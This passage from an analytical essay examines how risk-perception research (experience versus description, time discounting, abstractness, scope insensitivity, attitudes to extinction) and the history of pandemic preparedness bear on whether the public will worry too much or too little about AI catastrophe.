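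People who can rely on experience also give less weight to complicated descriptions. This puts people who warn about AI at a disadvantage, because their arguments often concern what an unfamiliar kind of system might do several steps into the future. The reassuring evidence is much simpler, namely that the user tried the system yesterday and nothing terrible happened.

A bad experience can have the opposite effect. Hertwig and Wulff report that drivers are much less likely to speed in the two months after a severe collision, but return to their old habits as they make more safe journeys. People who have lived through a severe economic shock, such as the Great Depression, take fewer financial risks. Someone who avoids an activity after one bad result may never discover that it is usually safe.

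An AI disaster that left survivors could therefore turn neglect into excessive fear, at least for a time. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* describes an experiment consistent with this. People gave too little weight to rare events they had experienced, but the bias was smaller when those events were also extreme gains or losses. This effect may not extend to extinction, the most extreme loss possible, because the people in the experiment learned about the extreme outcomes by encountering them, which nobody can do with extinction.

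Hertwig and Wulff ask whether simulations could make up for missing experience by letting people encounter rare risks safely. The designer of a simulation about a vaccine or an investment can use recorded frequencies. For AI catastrophe, the designer would have to invent a frequency, and people who saw a disaster in one run out of ten would learn mainly what the designer believed.

### From sixty-four cents to extinction

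The largest loss in the Haifa experiment was worth 64 cents. In Nottingham, Cubitt and colleagues offered prizes of up to £16 and no losses. People might think more carefully when their lives are at stake, or they might be too frightened to think about probability, as the experiments on electric shocks and drug side effects suggest. Experiments with such small stakes can't show which is more likely.

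Neither experiment included an event with a probability below 2.5%. The figure of 72 times too much weight for a one-in-a-million risk was therefore extrapolated from the weighting function, not observed. At such low odds, some people may ignore a risk completely, as in the insurance experiments Sunstein described.

The gap was largest in gambles where one option was certain, but AI policy offers no certain option. Continuing to develop AI might lead to catastrophe, and stopping might mean losing new medicines or leaving development to a less careful country. This choice is more like the gambles between two uncertain options, where the gap averaged only 7.5 points. Both choices about AI may involve rare events, so errors in weighting them could partly cancel out.

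The experiments are more useful for predicting how people will respond to different kinds of information. They give good reason to expect that a long run without disaster will reassure people more than it should, partly for psychological reasons and partly because small samples often contain no rare events. It is less certain that people will give too much weight to a described AI catastrophe, because that prediction comes from experiments in which participants knew the odds.

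Even if the formula were exactly right, the distortion would be small compared with the disagreement about how likely AI catastrophe is. Suppose someone thinks the chance is one in a million and gives it 72 times too much weight. If the true chance is 1%, that person still gives it less than a hundredth of the weight it deserves.

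## How distance in time, abstractness and diffuse victims change concern

After September 11, 2001, the United States went to great lengths to prevent more terrorism and did little about climate change. Either danger might prove catastrophic, and nobody could say how likely that was. But terrorists had already killed thousands of people on a day everyone remembered, the culprits were identifiable, and another attack could come at any time. Climate change had no comparable event or obvious villain, and its victims were mostly in the future. AI catastrophe shares some features with terrorism and some with climate change.

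### Terrorism and warming

Sunstein (2006), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, rejected the common view that national character leads Europeans to take precautions while Americans wait for proof. The United States went to war in Iraq to prevent a possible danger, while France and Germany wanted clearer proof of it. Americans also took strong precautions against abandoned waste dumps, but not against indoor air pollution or obesity. No country can guard against everything, so Sunstein asked why each one guards against the dangers it does.

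He thought much of the answer was the availability heuristic. Americans could easily recall a terrorist attack, but few could recall a harm they knew warming had caused, and most people would not see such harm until it was too late to prevent it. He also thought people roughly weigh a precaution's cost against its benefits. Cutting greenhouse gases would have been unusually expensive for the United States, so Americans had a reason to hold back even if they could easily picture a flooded city.

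Europeans had not seen much harm from warming either, yet they were willing to act against it. Sunstein considered this the real puzzle, and it shows that people don't always need a vivid example of a danger before they act on it. Europeans did have vivid examples of other dangers, and he cited research on the food scares of the 1990s. The main one was mad cow disease, which killed about a hundred people and made Europeans more suspicious of genetically modified food. If caution spreads from one technology to another in this way, a much smaller accident, perhaps one that doesn't involve AI, might make people fear AI catastrophe. Sunstein offered his account as a hypothesis because nobody had comprehensive data on how risk perceptions differ between countries.

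The scales of dread and unfamiliarity leave much of this unexplained. Warming is the same hazard on both sides of the Atlantic, so its newness and deadliness can't explain why Europeans and Americans reacted differently. Even if the two publics would rate it differently on the scales, something else would have to explain the difference in ratings. Sunstein agreed that we can learn a great deal from the psychometric paradigm, but he preferred to start from availability because it is simpler.

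The psychologist Elke Weber explained in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that how people perceive the risk of global warming depends on what they imagine. If they think of a gradual change in temperature and storms, the danger seems well understood and controllable, since someone who finds Miami too hot can move to Vancouver. Only a sudden, worldwide catastrophe, like the one in the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, is likely to cause dread. The same probably applies to AI, because someone who hears "AI risk" and thinks of a faulty chatbot has no reason to feel dread.

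Terrorism also has a culprit, whereas nearly everyone who drives a car or heats a house contributes a little to warming. Arithmetic of Compassion quotes Bryan Walsh, who compares this to an office dispute in which nobody takes responsibility because everyone is implicated. People are more alarmed by nuclear waste than by equally risky radon, which suggests that blame matters.

Terrorism and global warming differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Experiments can change one feature and hold the others constant.

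### Harm that is years away

Weber argues that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that statistical forecasts of slow harm, such as those about global warming, worry few people. Climate scientists worry more, partly because some have seen the changes in the Arctic firsthand and partly because they are trained to rely on models.

Delay weakens worry in at least two ways. People care less about costs and benefits that come later, and the drop is steepest at the start. Psychologists often describe this with a hyperbolic curve:

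weight = 1 / (1 + *k* × delay in years)

Suppose *k* is 0.25. A one-year delay then takes 20% off the weight of a harm, while moving it from five years away to six takes only 10% off the weight it still has. A harm fifty years away has about 7% of the weight of the same harm today. Someone who discounted by a steady 3% a year, as a bank might, would give it about 23%. Precautions have to be paid for now, at full weight, so they seem not worth the expense. Weber thought the curve mostly restates what people do without explaining it.

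Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. A hurricane due tomorrow brings to mind broken windows and a drive inland, while coastal flooding in fifty years brings to mind few specific images. Abstract ideas stir little emotion, so the distant flood causes little worry even in someone who accepts that it is coming.

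Some experiments have tested abstractness without any delay. In one that Sunstein described, students read about an invented illness, "Hyposcenia-B", that was spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused muscle aches, low energy and severe headaches, and others that it caused an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. All of them then imagined having it for three weeks and wrote down what that would be like. Those who had read about the aches and headaches, which are easier to imagine, thought themselves far more likely to catch it. Wording alone can matter too. Weber cited a finding that reports of "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used its scientific names.

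Dutt and Gonzalez also found an effect of delay in an experiment on climate choices. People who read a description of the options chose the risky one more often when the harm would come late than when it would come early. Timing made no difference among people who learned about the consequences from experience. People know about AI catastrophe only from description, the condition in which delay mattered.

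Impatience can be reduced, however. Weber and colleagues found that people choosing between having something now and having more of it later usually think first of reasons to take it now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. When the researchers asked people to list the reasons for waiting first, their impatience fell drastically. Weber left open whether changing the order would also affect how endangered people feel.

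Frightening people about one danger may make them worry less about others. Weber described a study in which Argentine farmers rated their worries about weather, politics and prices while planning a season's crops. After receiving a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. Weber called this a finite pool of worry, and thought that fear of terrorism had similarly reduced Americans' concern about the environment. If worry is limited in this way, warnings about AI compete for concern with warnings about other dangers.

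She also proposed that people tend to take one precaution and then stop, because the first step relieves their worry even if it does little to reduce the danger. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47). This is weak evidence of a bias, since a farmer who can store grain may need insurance less.

### Too many victims to picture

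In the usual example of scope insensitivity, researchers asked three groups of people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so the offer rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

This needn't mean that people ignore numbers, since someone who can spare $80 a year for wildlife will offer about $80 in each case. Economists have also disputed how common the effect is. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* responds to the criticism that few studies had tested different quantities on separate groups, and counts more than thirty such tests. In Sunstein's arsenic experiment, offers rose with the risk, but much more slowly than the risk did. It is fairly safe to say that concern seldom grows in proportion to the harm, but the bird example is an extreme case.

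Psychic numbing is the bolder claim that sympathy shrinks as the number of victims grows. According to the psychologist Paul Slovic, sympathy can begin to fade when the number of people in need rises from one to two. A related claim is that people give more to a victim they can identify than to victims described only by statistics. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that teaching people about this inconsistency made them give less to the identified victim and no more to the others.

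Two attempts to reproduce these findings have failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, records a 2024 attempt by Maier and colleagues in which identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no support for its result, that people gave more to an identified victim only if there was just one. Other teams have reported in several countries that compassion fades as the number of victims rises, so the idea may be partly right, but it is weak support for an argument about AI.

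People can have a strong reason to care about human extinction even if they feel no sympathy for strangers, because they would die too, along with their children and friends. Walsh pointed out that climate change is unusual among the dangers he studied because its worst effects would fall on later generations. In an AI catastrophe, as in a nuclear war, people alive today would be the first victims.

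### Extinction and near-extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public how much worse it would be if a catastrophe killed everyone than if it killed nearly everyone, adapting a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted people who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

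Separate groups read different versions. One concerned zebras, and another described people who became sterile but did not die. A third version reminded people that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, while extinction would end it. The last promised a future without war, crime or sadness unless humanity went extinct. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

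| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, with a promise of a very good future | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% did in the version with a very good future. Every increase over the basic version was statistically significant except the one among Americans in the sterility version. The researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future that would be lost.

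The majority's answer is not an example of scope insensitivity, though. With eight billion people alive, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead adds 6.4 billion deaths and the step from 80% to 100% adds 1.6 billion, so anyone who simply counts deaths should say the first step is worse. Most participants left out the value of people not yet born, and philosophers disagree about how much that should count. The reminder changed many answers, which suggests that some people had never considered the long-term future, rather than considered and dismissed it.

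People who had made reducing existential risk their main cause answered very differently. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected in the basic version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. So some of their disagreement with the public may come from different values, and might remain even if everyone agreed about the probability.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause at 5% within a hundred years, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15% this century. They said the chance would have to reach 30% and 40%, respectively, before preventing extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In a later survey, Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, below homelessness and law and order and above transportation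 and car crashes.

A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected toll of 400 million, so by that measure alone these people give extinction too little weight. They don't seem to think the problem is hopeless, since 92% of the Americans surveyed said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But they may doubt that more money would help much, or believe that people suffering now have a stronger claim to it.

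Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Yet the two groups hardly differed when they chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on problems such as healthcare and education (0.64 against 0.54, on a scale from −3 to 3).

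In another experiment, people spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply probability by harm. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%, but their thresholds and priorities stayed the same. Coleman and colleagues suspect that priorities are fairly fixed and do not come from beliefs about likelihood. If they are right, persuading the public that AI is more or less dangerous might change people's stated estimates of the probability but have little effect on their priorities.

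### Making a distant risk feel close

Weber hoped that simulations of what warming would do to people's own homes might alarm them in a way that statistics had not. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar program, which asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story about how some future event would affect their own lives. It drafts an opening and suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

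Two experiments tested the program, each on a different topic. In one, with 1,007 Americans, some participants used the program to write for about six minutes about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. For comparison, other participants read a short story written by experts or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

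Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close people felt the issue was to their own lives and what policies they favoured. They reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary:

| Topic and comparison | Felt closeness | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the vignette | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
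| Satellites, against the vignette | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average person who wrote a story scored higher than about 64% of those who read the vignette. That is a moderate effect for six minutes' work, and it was almost the same for both topics. The effect on policy support was small for science funding and fairly large for satellites, but the two experiments measured it with different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The vignette in the first experiment also told a different kind of story, about a girl whose cancer was cured, so some of the difference may come from the plot.

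Participants who knew little about science funding changed their views more (0.32 against the vignette), while those who knew more hardly changed theirs. Few people have thought much about satellite security. But AI catastrophe has been in the news for years, so a personalised story might make it feel closer without changing many opinions about policy.

Neither experiment was about AI catastrophe, and the program would be hard to apply to extinction because it shows how an event would affect the rest of someone's life, and nobody would survive. A designer could describe the weeks beforehand, or a lesser disaster, but would then be measuring concern about those. The stories also assume that the event happens, so they could make people more concerned about a danger however unlikely it is. This would help where people neglect a real risk, but it would also encourage them to exaggerate remote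 ones.

### Where AI stands now

AI catastrophe used to seem far off, as warming does. In the early 2020s many forecasters still put human-level AI several decades away, but they have since moved their dates much closer. On the curve above, moving a harm from fifty years away to five raises its weight about sixfold, from 7% to 44%. The exact figures depend on an arbitrary choice of *k*, but the weight rises for any positive *k*. People who have heard the newer forecasts should therefore worry more than they did, even if they think catastrophe is no more likely.

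AI also has potential culprits, because a handful of well-known companies build the most capable systems. But oil companies are well known too, and this did not make global warming feel like terrorism. People who burn petrol share some responsibility for the damage, and people who use chatbots every day may be equally slow to see AI companies as villains. Terrorists also intend to kill, whereas AI companies say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe, and none has caused one.

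AI catastrophe is abstract. "Loss of human control" describes no particular event, and people who warn about it disagree over how it would happen. Films show it vividly, as robots with guns, but people may dismiss that as fiction. Nobody can name a future victim, either. News reports can show the family of someone harmed by a chatbot, and this may raise more concern about AI than forecasts of catastrophe do, though the concern is about a different danger.

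The table shows only whether each feature should raise or lower concern about AI catastrophe. The effects can't be added up to find whether people worry too much or too little, because the experiments measured different things, from donations to judged probabilities, and none varied all the features together. Some features also overlap, since a distant event is usually abstract as well.

| Feature | Predicted effect on concern | Strength of the evidence | Does AI catastrophe have it? |
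|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Raises it | Weak: new hazards do not consistently seem riskier | Yes, though everyday AI is becoming familiar |
| Dread | Raises it | Strong for how risky people call a hazard, mixed for whether they ignore the odds | Deadly and uncontrollable by definition, but gut fear may be mild |
| Lack of experience | Lowers it | Strong in gambles, weaker for dangers known only from warnings | Yes |
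| Abstractness | Lowers it | Moderate: vivid symptoms and personal stories have clear effects, but not always on policy views | Largely, despite the films |
| Distance in time | Lowers it | Moderate: people discount delayed harm, but the effect can disappear with experience | Less than a few years ago |
| Diffuse victims | Lowers it | Mixed: concern grows too slowly with numbers, but two attempts to repeat identified-victim experiments failed | Yes, though everyone alive is a potential victim |
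| Identifiable culprit | Raises it | Limited: mainly the comparison of nuclear waste with radon | Partly: the companies are known but have caused no catastrophe |

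## Whether dread led to preparation: pandemics before and after COVID-19

Pandemics are deadly and hard to control, which should make people fear them, but most years pass without one and nobody can name the victims in advance, which should make people complacent. AI catastrophe shares most of these features, though it lacks their long history. If people dreaded pandemics before 2020 and governments still failed to prepare, widespread fear of AI does not guarantee that anyone will do much about it.

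### How frightened people were

In August 2014, Ebola was spreading in West Africa and the United States had no known cases. A poll by the Harvard School of Public Health (2014) found that 39% of American adults were concerned about a large outbreak in the country, and 26% were concerned that they or a close relative might fall ill within a year. Thomas Eric Duncan, the first person diagnosed in the United States, died in Dallas on 8 October. Arizona Public Radio (2014) reported that 52% were worried about an American outbreak in a new poll that began that day.

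*Ebola in the United States* (SteelFisher, Blendon and Lasala-Blanco, 2015) reports that by November 2014, Americans ranked Ebola as the country's third most urgent health problem, behind only the cost of health care and access to it. They ranked it above cancer and heart disease, which together cause nearly half of American deaths. By then, two people had caught Ebola inside the country, and both had survived.

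Americans were fairly calm about the odds of an Ebola outbreak, even though their fear of the disease looks clearly exaggerated. KFF's *Few Americans Expect a Widespread Ebola Outbreak Here* (2014) reported that 45% worried that they or a relative would catch Ebola, while 73% thought it would probably stay confined to a small number of American cases, so at least 18% held both views. *Public Understanding of Ebola Risks* (Fischhoff, Wong-Parodi and colleagues, 2017), based on a survey of 3,447 Americans in early 2015, described the public as "mastering an unfamiliar threat".

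Surveys during the SARS outbreak of 2003 found even less personal fear. In *SARS Risk Perception, Knowledge, Precautions, and Information Sources, the Netherlands*, 38.9% of respondents were worried about SARS as a health problem, but only 4.9% were worried about catching it. The Netherlands was far from the outbreak, which might explain the low figure, but *Crisis Prevention and Management during SARS Outbreak, Singapore* found high anxiety in just 2.9% of people in Singapore, where the disease was spreading. In that survey, 14% thought they were likely to catch it.

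Some people did react badly to SARS. *Fear and Stigma* describes calls to a hotline run for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency. In May 2003, about a tenth of the sampled calls about SARS expressed fear or prejudice, and 187 callers were afraid to buy Asian merchandise. But people who call a hotline are probably more anxious than most.

Few of these surveys used the scales of dread and unfamiliarity. *Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)* argues that an outbreak that the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency probably scores high on both, because the infection is invisible, poorly understood and possibly fatal, and may at first have no cure. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the nature of the hazard rather than from people's ratings.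 When *Credible Threat* analysed people's ratings of the coronavirus, dread, threat and moral judgment merged into a single dimension, and the other scales formed no clear pattern. So dread was part of how people thought about the virus, but the analysis does not show how strongly they felt it.

According to the polls, outbreaks frightened a large minority of people, and sometimes a small majority, and the fear rose when a case appeared nearby. The polls provide no evidence that people dreaded pandemics between outbreaks.

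### The warning of September 2019

The WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to check how ready the world was for the next emergency. Its first annual report, *A World at Risk* (2019), appeared about three months before the first cases of COVID-19. In the foreword, the Board's two chairs warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. They criticized "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments step up their efforts during a serious threat and forget about them when it subsides.

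The Board's estimate of 80 million deaths implies a much lower death rate than that of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed up to 50 million people, or 2.8% of the world's population. The same share of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have been about 215 million.

Preparation looked cheap beside the losses it might prevent. These are some of the figures the Board collected:

| Item | Estimated cost |
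|---|---|
| Acceptable preparedness in most countries | $1–2 per person per year |
| Stronger human and animal health systems | $1.9–3.4 billion per year |
| SARS, 2003 | Over $40 billion |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | $45–55 billion |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 | $53 billion |
| A new pandemic as severe as 1918 | $3 trillion |

If a pandemic like that of 1918 had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected economic loss would be $30 billion a year, roughly ten times the cost of strengthening health systems. That figure excludes the value of the lives lost. Stronger systems would not prevent all of the economic loss, but they would pay for themselves by preventing about a tenth of it.

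Governments had mostly not paid for preparations. By July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health emergencies and 51 had worked out what theirs would cost, but none of the plans was fully funded. Only a third of countries could detect and report outbreaks as required by the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries gain these abilities, but its members had not monitored whether they kept the promise. The WHO's emergency fund was empty after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board wanted it topped up to $100 million a year.

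"Neglect" is still too strong a word for some of this record. Manufacturers could make an estimated 6.4 billion doses of influenza vaccine, and 151 laboratories in 115 countries were watching for new strains. A coalition founded in 2017 to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases had raised $750 million. South Korea contained a possible second outbreak of MERS, a disease related to SARS, in 2018. Nigeria's earlier preparations helped it stop Ebola quickly.

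Much of the effort, though, went into influenza, and COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus. The Board noted that scientists had made very little progress on vaccines and drugs for other respiratory diseases, and that the main international agreement on sharing virus samples covered only pandemic influenza.

In the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *State of the World's Preparedness* (2023), the chairs looked back on the warning from four years earlier and wrote that it "could not have been more accurate". The Board deserves credit for naming the right kind of disease, but it was also an advocate for more spending, and it had given neither a date nor a probability. Others had issued much the same warning before. CIDRAP's *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps* quotes Ali Khan, a public health dean, who said at the time that the main message was nothing new. A warning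 that people repeat every year about an event with precedents will eventually come true, so the fact that it came true doesn't show that they judged the odds well. The unfunded plans are better evidence of neglect, because they were the governments' own.

### The insurance that almost nobody bought

Companies also had a chance to protect themselves. In May 2018 the insurance broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and a technology firm, Metabiota, launched PathogenRX, a policy to cover business income lost in a pandemic. Ordinary policies were little help because they usually covered lost income only after physical damage to the premises, and most excluded communicable disease. Insurers had added those exclusions after SARS, swine flu and Ebola to protect themselves in future outbreaks.

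No company bought the pandemic insurance product PathogenRX before COVID-19, according to Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020). "Nobody" may be a slight exaggeration, since a lawyer quoted by Insurance Times said that take-up of such products was very low and mostly limited to very large international businesses.

The club that runs the Wimbledon championships was a famous exception, although its policy was different. It had paid about £1.5 million a year for 17 years, some £25 million in all, and received £114 million when it cancelled the 2020 tournament. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a £1.5 million premium for a £114 million payout is fair if the chance of cancellation is about 1 in 76 each year. There had been no pandemic as severe as that of 1918 for about a century, so the price was not obviously bad for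 an organisation that earns most of its money in a fortnight.

People in the insurance trade suspected that other firms had misjudged the danger. Julia Graham of Airmic, a British association of risk managers, told Insurance Times that many companies had listed a pandemic among their risks, but few had checked the wording of their policies because the event seemed so distant. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re thought companies had underestimated their exposure, which made a correctly priced policy look expensive. This fits the findings about rare events that people have not experienced. But Kraut was selling the product, so he had a reason to think that customers who found it too expensive were mistaken.

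A company could have had sound reasons to decline. PathogenRX was a parametric policy, which paid an agreed sum if some measure of the outbreak reached a set level. A firm could lose most of its customers and receive nothing because the measure fell just short. Other policies capped their payments at sums such as £50,000, which would hardly help a sizeable business.

The size of the possible losses also limited what insurers could offer. Fire insurance works because only a few insured buildings burn down in any year, and the premiums from the rest pay for them. A pandemic damages businesses worldwide at once. Richter and Wilson (2020), in *Covid-19*, concluded that this may make lost business income in a pandemic uninsurable. Marsh itself expected Munich Re to run out of capacity unless other insurers and investors shared the risk.

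Firms might also have expected somebody else to pay. A government that orders shops to close will face heavy pressure to compensate them, and a firm that foresees this has less reason to buy cover. Insurers can face pressure too. Richter and Wilson describe bills introduced in eight American states in 2020 that would have made insurers pay claims despite the exclusions. They also suggest that insurance may influence the decision to shut down. Wimbledon, which had such cover, cancelled, while the French Open, which lacked it, postponed.

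Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the low demand. The lack of orders fits the idea that people neglect rare disasters, but price, gaps in the cover and the hope of rescue could together explain much of it.

### The pandemic that never came

Governments have sometimes acted quickly and regretted it. In February 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Insurers would not cover vaccine manufacturers against lawsuits, so Congress made the federal government liable instead.

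Clinics opened in October and vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The virus did not spread beyond the base. In December officials suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the added risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases.

The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove that Ford was wrong to act. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, so even a 1% chance of a repeat meant an expected 6,750 deaths, far worse than 400 cases of a disorder that most patients survive. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, made a better objection. They criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone, and for not planning a point at which to reconsider.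 The government could have made the doses, stored them, and waited to see whether the virus spread.

Waiting was also risky because influenza spreads fast. If vaccinating 40 million people took ten weeks, a campaign that began after the virus had spread might have come too late for many of them. Still, by October the virus had been absent for months, and officials had good reason to reconsider.

Critics faulted the 2009 response to H1N1 influenza as either excessive or inadequate. The WHO declared a pandemic in June, and governments ordered large quantities of vaccine. France bought 94 million doses and vaccinated roughly 6 million people. The disease proved milder than officials had feared, and in 2010 a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO and national governments of exaggerating the danger. But the doses had arrived late, and Michael Osterholm, who directs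 the infectious disease centre that publishes CIDRAP, recalled that there was too little vaccine even for the second wave of infections.

Better preparation might have reduced both problems. If manufacturers could have made vaccine faster, governments could have ordered less at first and more if the disease turned out to be severe. Ten years later, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board pointed out that the technology for making influenza vaccine had hardly changed since the 1960s. An expensive emergency response can therefore result from earlier neglect, even when the spending looks like simple overreaction.

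False alarms may also make people less likely to act on the next warning, as Sunstein thought had happened in New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. A health minister who remembers warehouses of unused vaccine has reason to hesitate when another warning comes.

### After COVID-19

The world was not safer from pandemics in May 2026, according to the Board's last report, *A World on the Edge* (2026), even though COVID-19 had taught governments a much harsher lesson than SARS or Ebola a few years earlier. Health aid from richer countries to poorer ones had surged during COVID-19. It then fell back to levels last seen in 2009, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026). Vaccines against mpox took 24 to 27 months to reach the poor countries affected by recent outbreaks, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

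The day before the report came out, the WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of worse pandemic* (2026) noted that no approved vaccine or treatment existed for the species of the virus causing the outbreak.

The evidence about money is clearer than the evidence about safety. The 2026 report focused on the damage done by six emergencies of the past decade, and COVID-19 would dominate any such comparison. The WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, but better detection could explain some of the increase and may also have stopped some outbreaks from growing. A doctor interviewed by The Week said that hospitals now had faster tests and more intensive care units, oxygen and ventilators, but still thought the world was not ready for another major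 pandemic.

In the United States the retreat has been plain, though Congress resisted part of it:

- The White House proposed cutting the CDC's main programme for state and local emergency preparedness by 52%, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. It also wanted to cut a separate programme that prepares hospitals.
- Congress rejected many of the deepest cuts and kept the CDC's funding for 2026 at about $9.1 billion. But the agency had lost about 28% of its staff by May 2026, as Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports.
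- Since the start of 2025, states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion that was meant for responding to pandemics, according to an estimate cited by Abramsky (2026), in *Experts Sound the Alarm*, an article in the left-leaning outlet Truthout.
- The government left the WHO, which lost its biggest funder, and dismantled its own foreign aid agency, as Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now* describes.

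Some of this spending should have ended, because responding to a pandemic takes less money once it is over. The $11.4 billion is therefore not all a loss to future preparedness. It is also hard to say how much preparedness funding would be enough. The two main programmes that help American states and hospitals prepare awarded almost $900 million in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). That is about $2.60 per American, more than the $1–2 per person that most countries are supposed to need.

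Yet in July 2026 the federal health agencies asked for $53.3 billion over three years, or about $52 per American per year, as CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports. Flat funding would provide $20 billion. The request covers vaccine development, drug-resistant infections and nuclear and chemical threats as well as pandemics, and agencies rarely request less than they need. It shows that two official standards of preparedness can differ widely, even for a hazard with centuries of records.

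The American cuts may have more to do with priorities and distrust than with forgetting. Abramsky reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said, before he became health secretary, that he wanted to shift research from infectious diseases towards chronic ones. The Board also blamed a loss of trust in governments and scientific institutions during the pandemic. People who still resent school closures and vaccine disputes remember COVID-19, but may not want to fund the same institutions to prepare for another pandemic.

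### Fear at the wrong time

Pandemics can be both dreaded and neglected because fear rises when people are falling ill, as it did after the death in Dallas, but governments have to prepare in the years between outbreaks. Vaccine research, laboratories and trained staff take years to build up.

The market for PathogenRX followed this pattern closely. By April 2020 risk managers were calling Marsh every day to ask how the policy worked. A policy bought the previous November could have covered COVID-19, but new policies excluded the disease. Peter Lacovara, who led the team selling PathogenRX, compared the callers to people trying to insure a house that was already on fire.

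A programme that depends on yearly budgets is especially vulnerable. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each year's budget, its chance of surviving five in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%. One year in which something else seems more urgent is enough to end it, even if legislators are not hostile to it.

Timing doesn't explain everything. A burst of fear can do lasting good if people use it to create institutions that don't need fresh alarm every year. The hospital programme that the White House wanted to cut dates from the period after September 11, 2001, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025), and states run by both parties rely on it. The WHO's emergencies programme and the Board both grew out of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

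People also tend to fear a particular disease. In 2014 Americans were afraid of Ebola, which spreads through bodily fluids, but five years later the Board was most concerned about a virus that spreads through the air. If Americans had stayed afraid of Ebola, they might still have demanded the wrong precautions for an airborne virus.

### What carries over to AI

The history of pandemics is a good reason not to treat worry in polls as a sign that society is prepared. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. That is a larger share than the 52% who worried about an Ebola outbreak, and the fear of Ebola did not lead to full funding for a single national plan.

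The timing may be different for AI. Fear of Ebola in America rose with the first cases there, while concern about AI catastrophe has become widespread without any catastrophe. If that concern lasts, the public might be worried for years while governments still have time to prepare. It could also fade as people use AI without serious harm, or rise and fall with smaller accidents. We cannot tell from the history of pandemics which is more likely.

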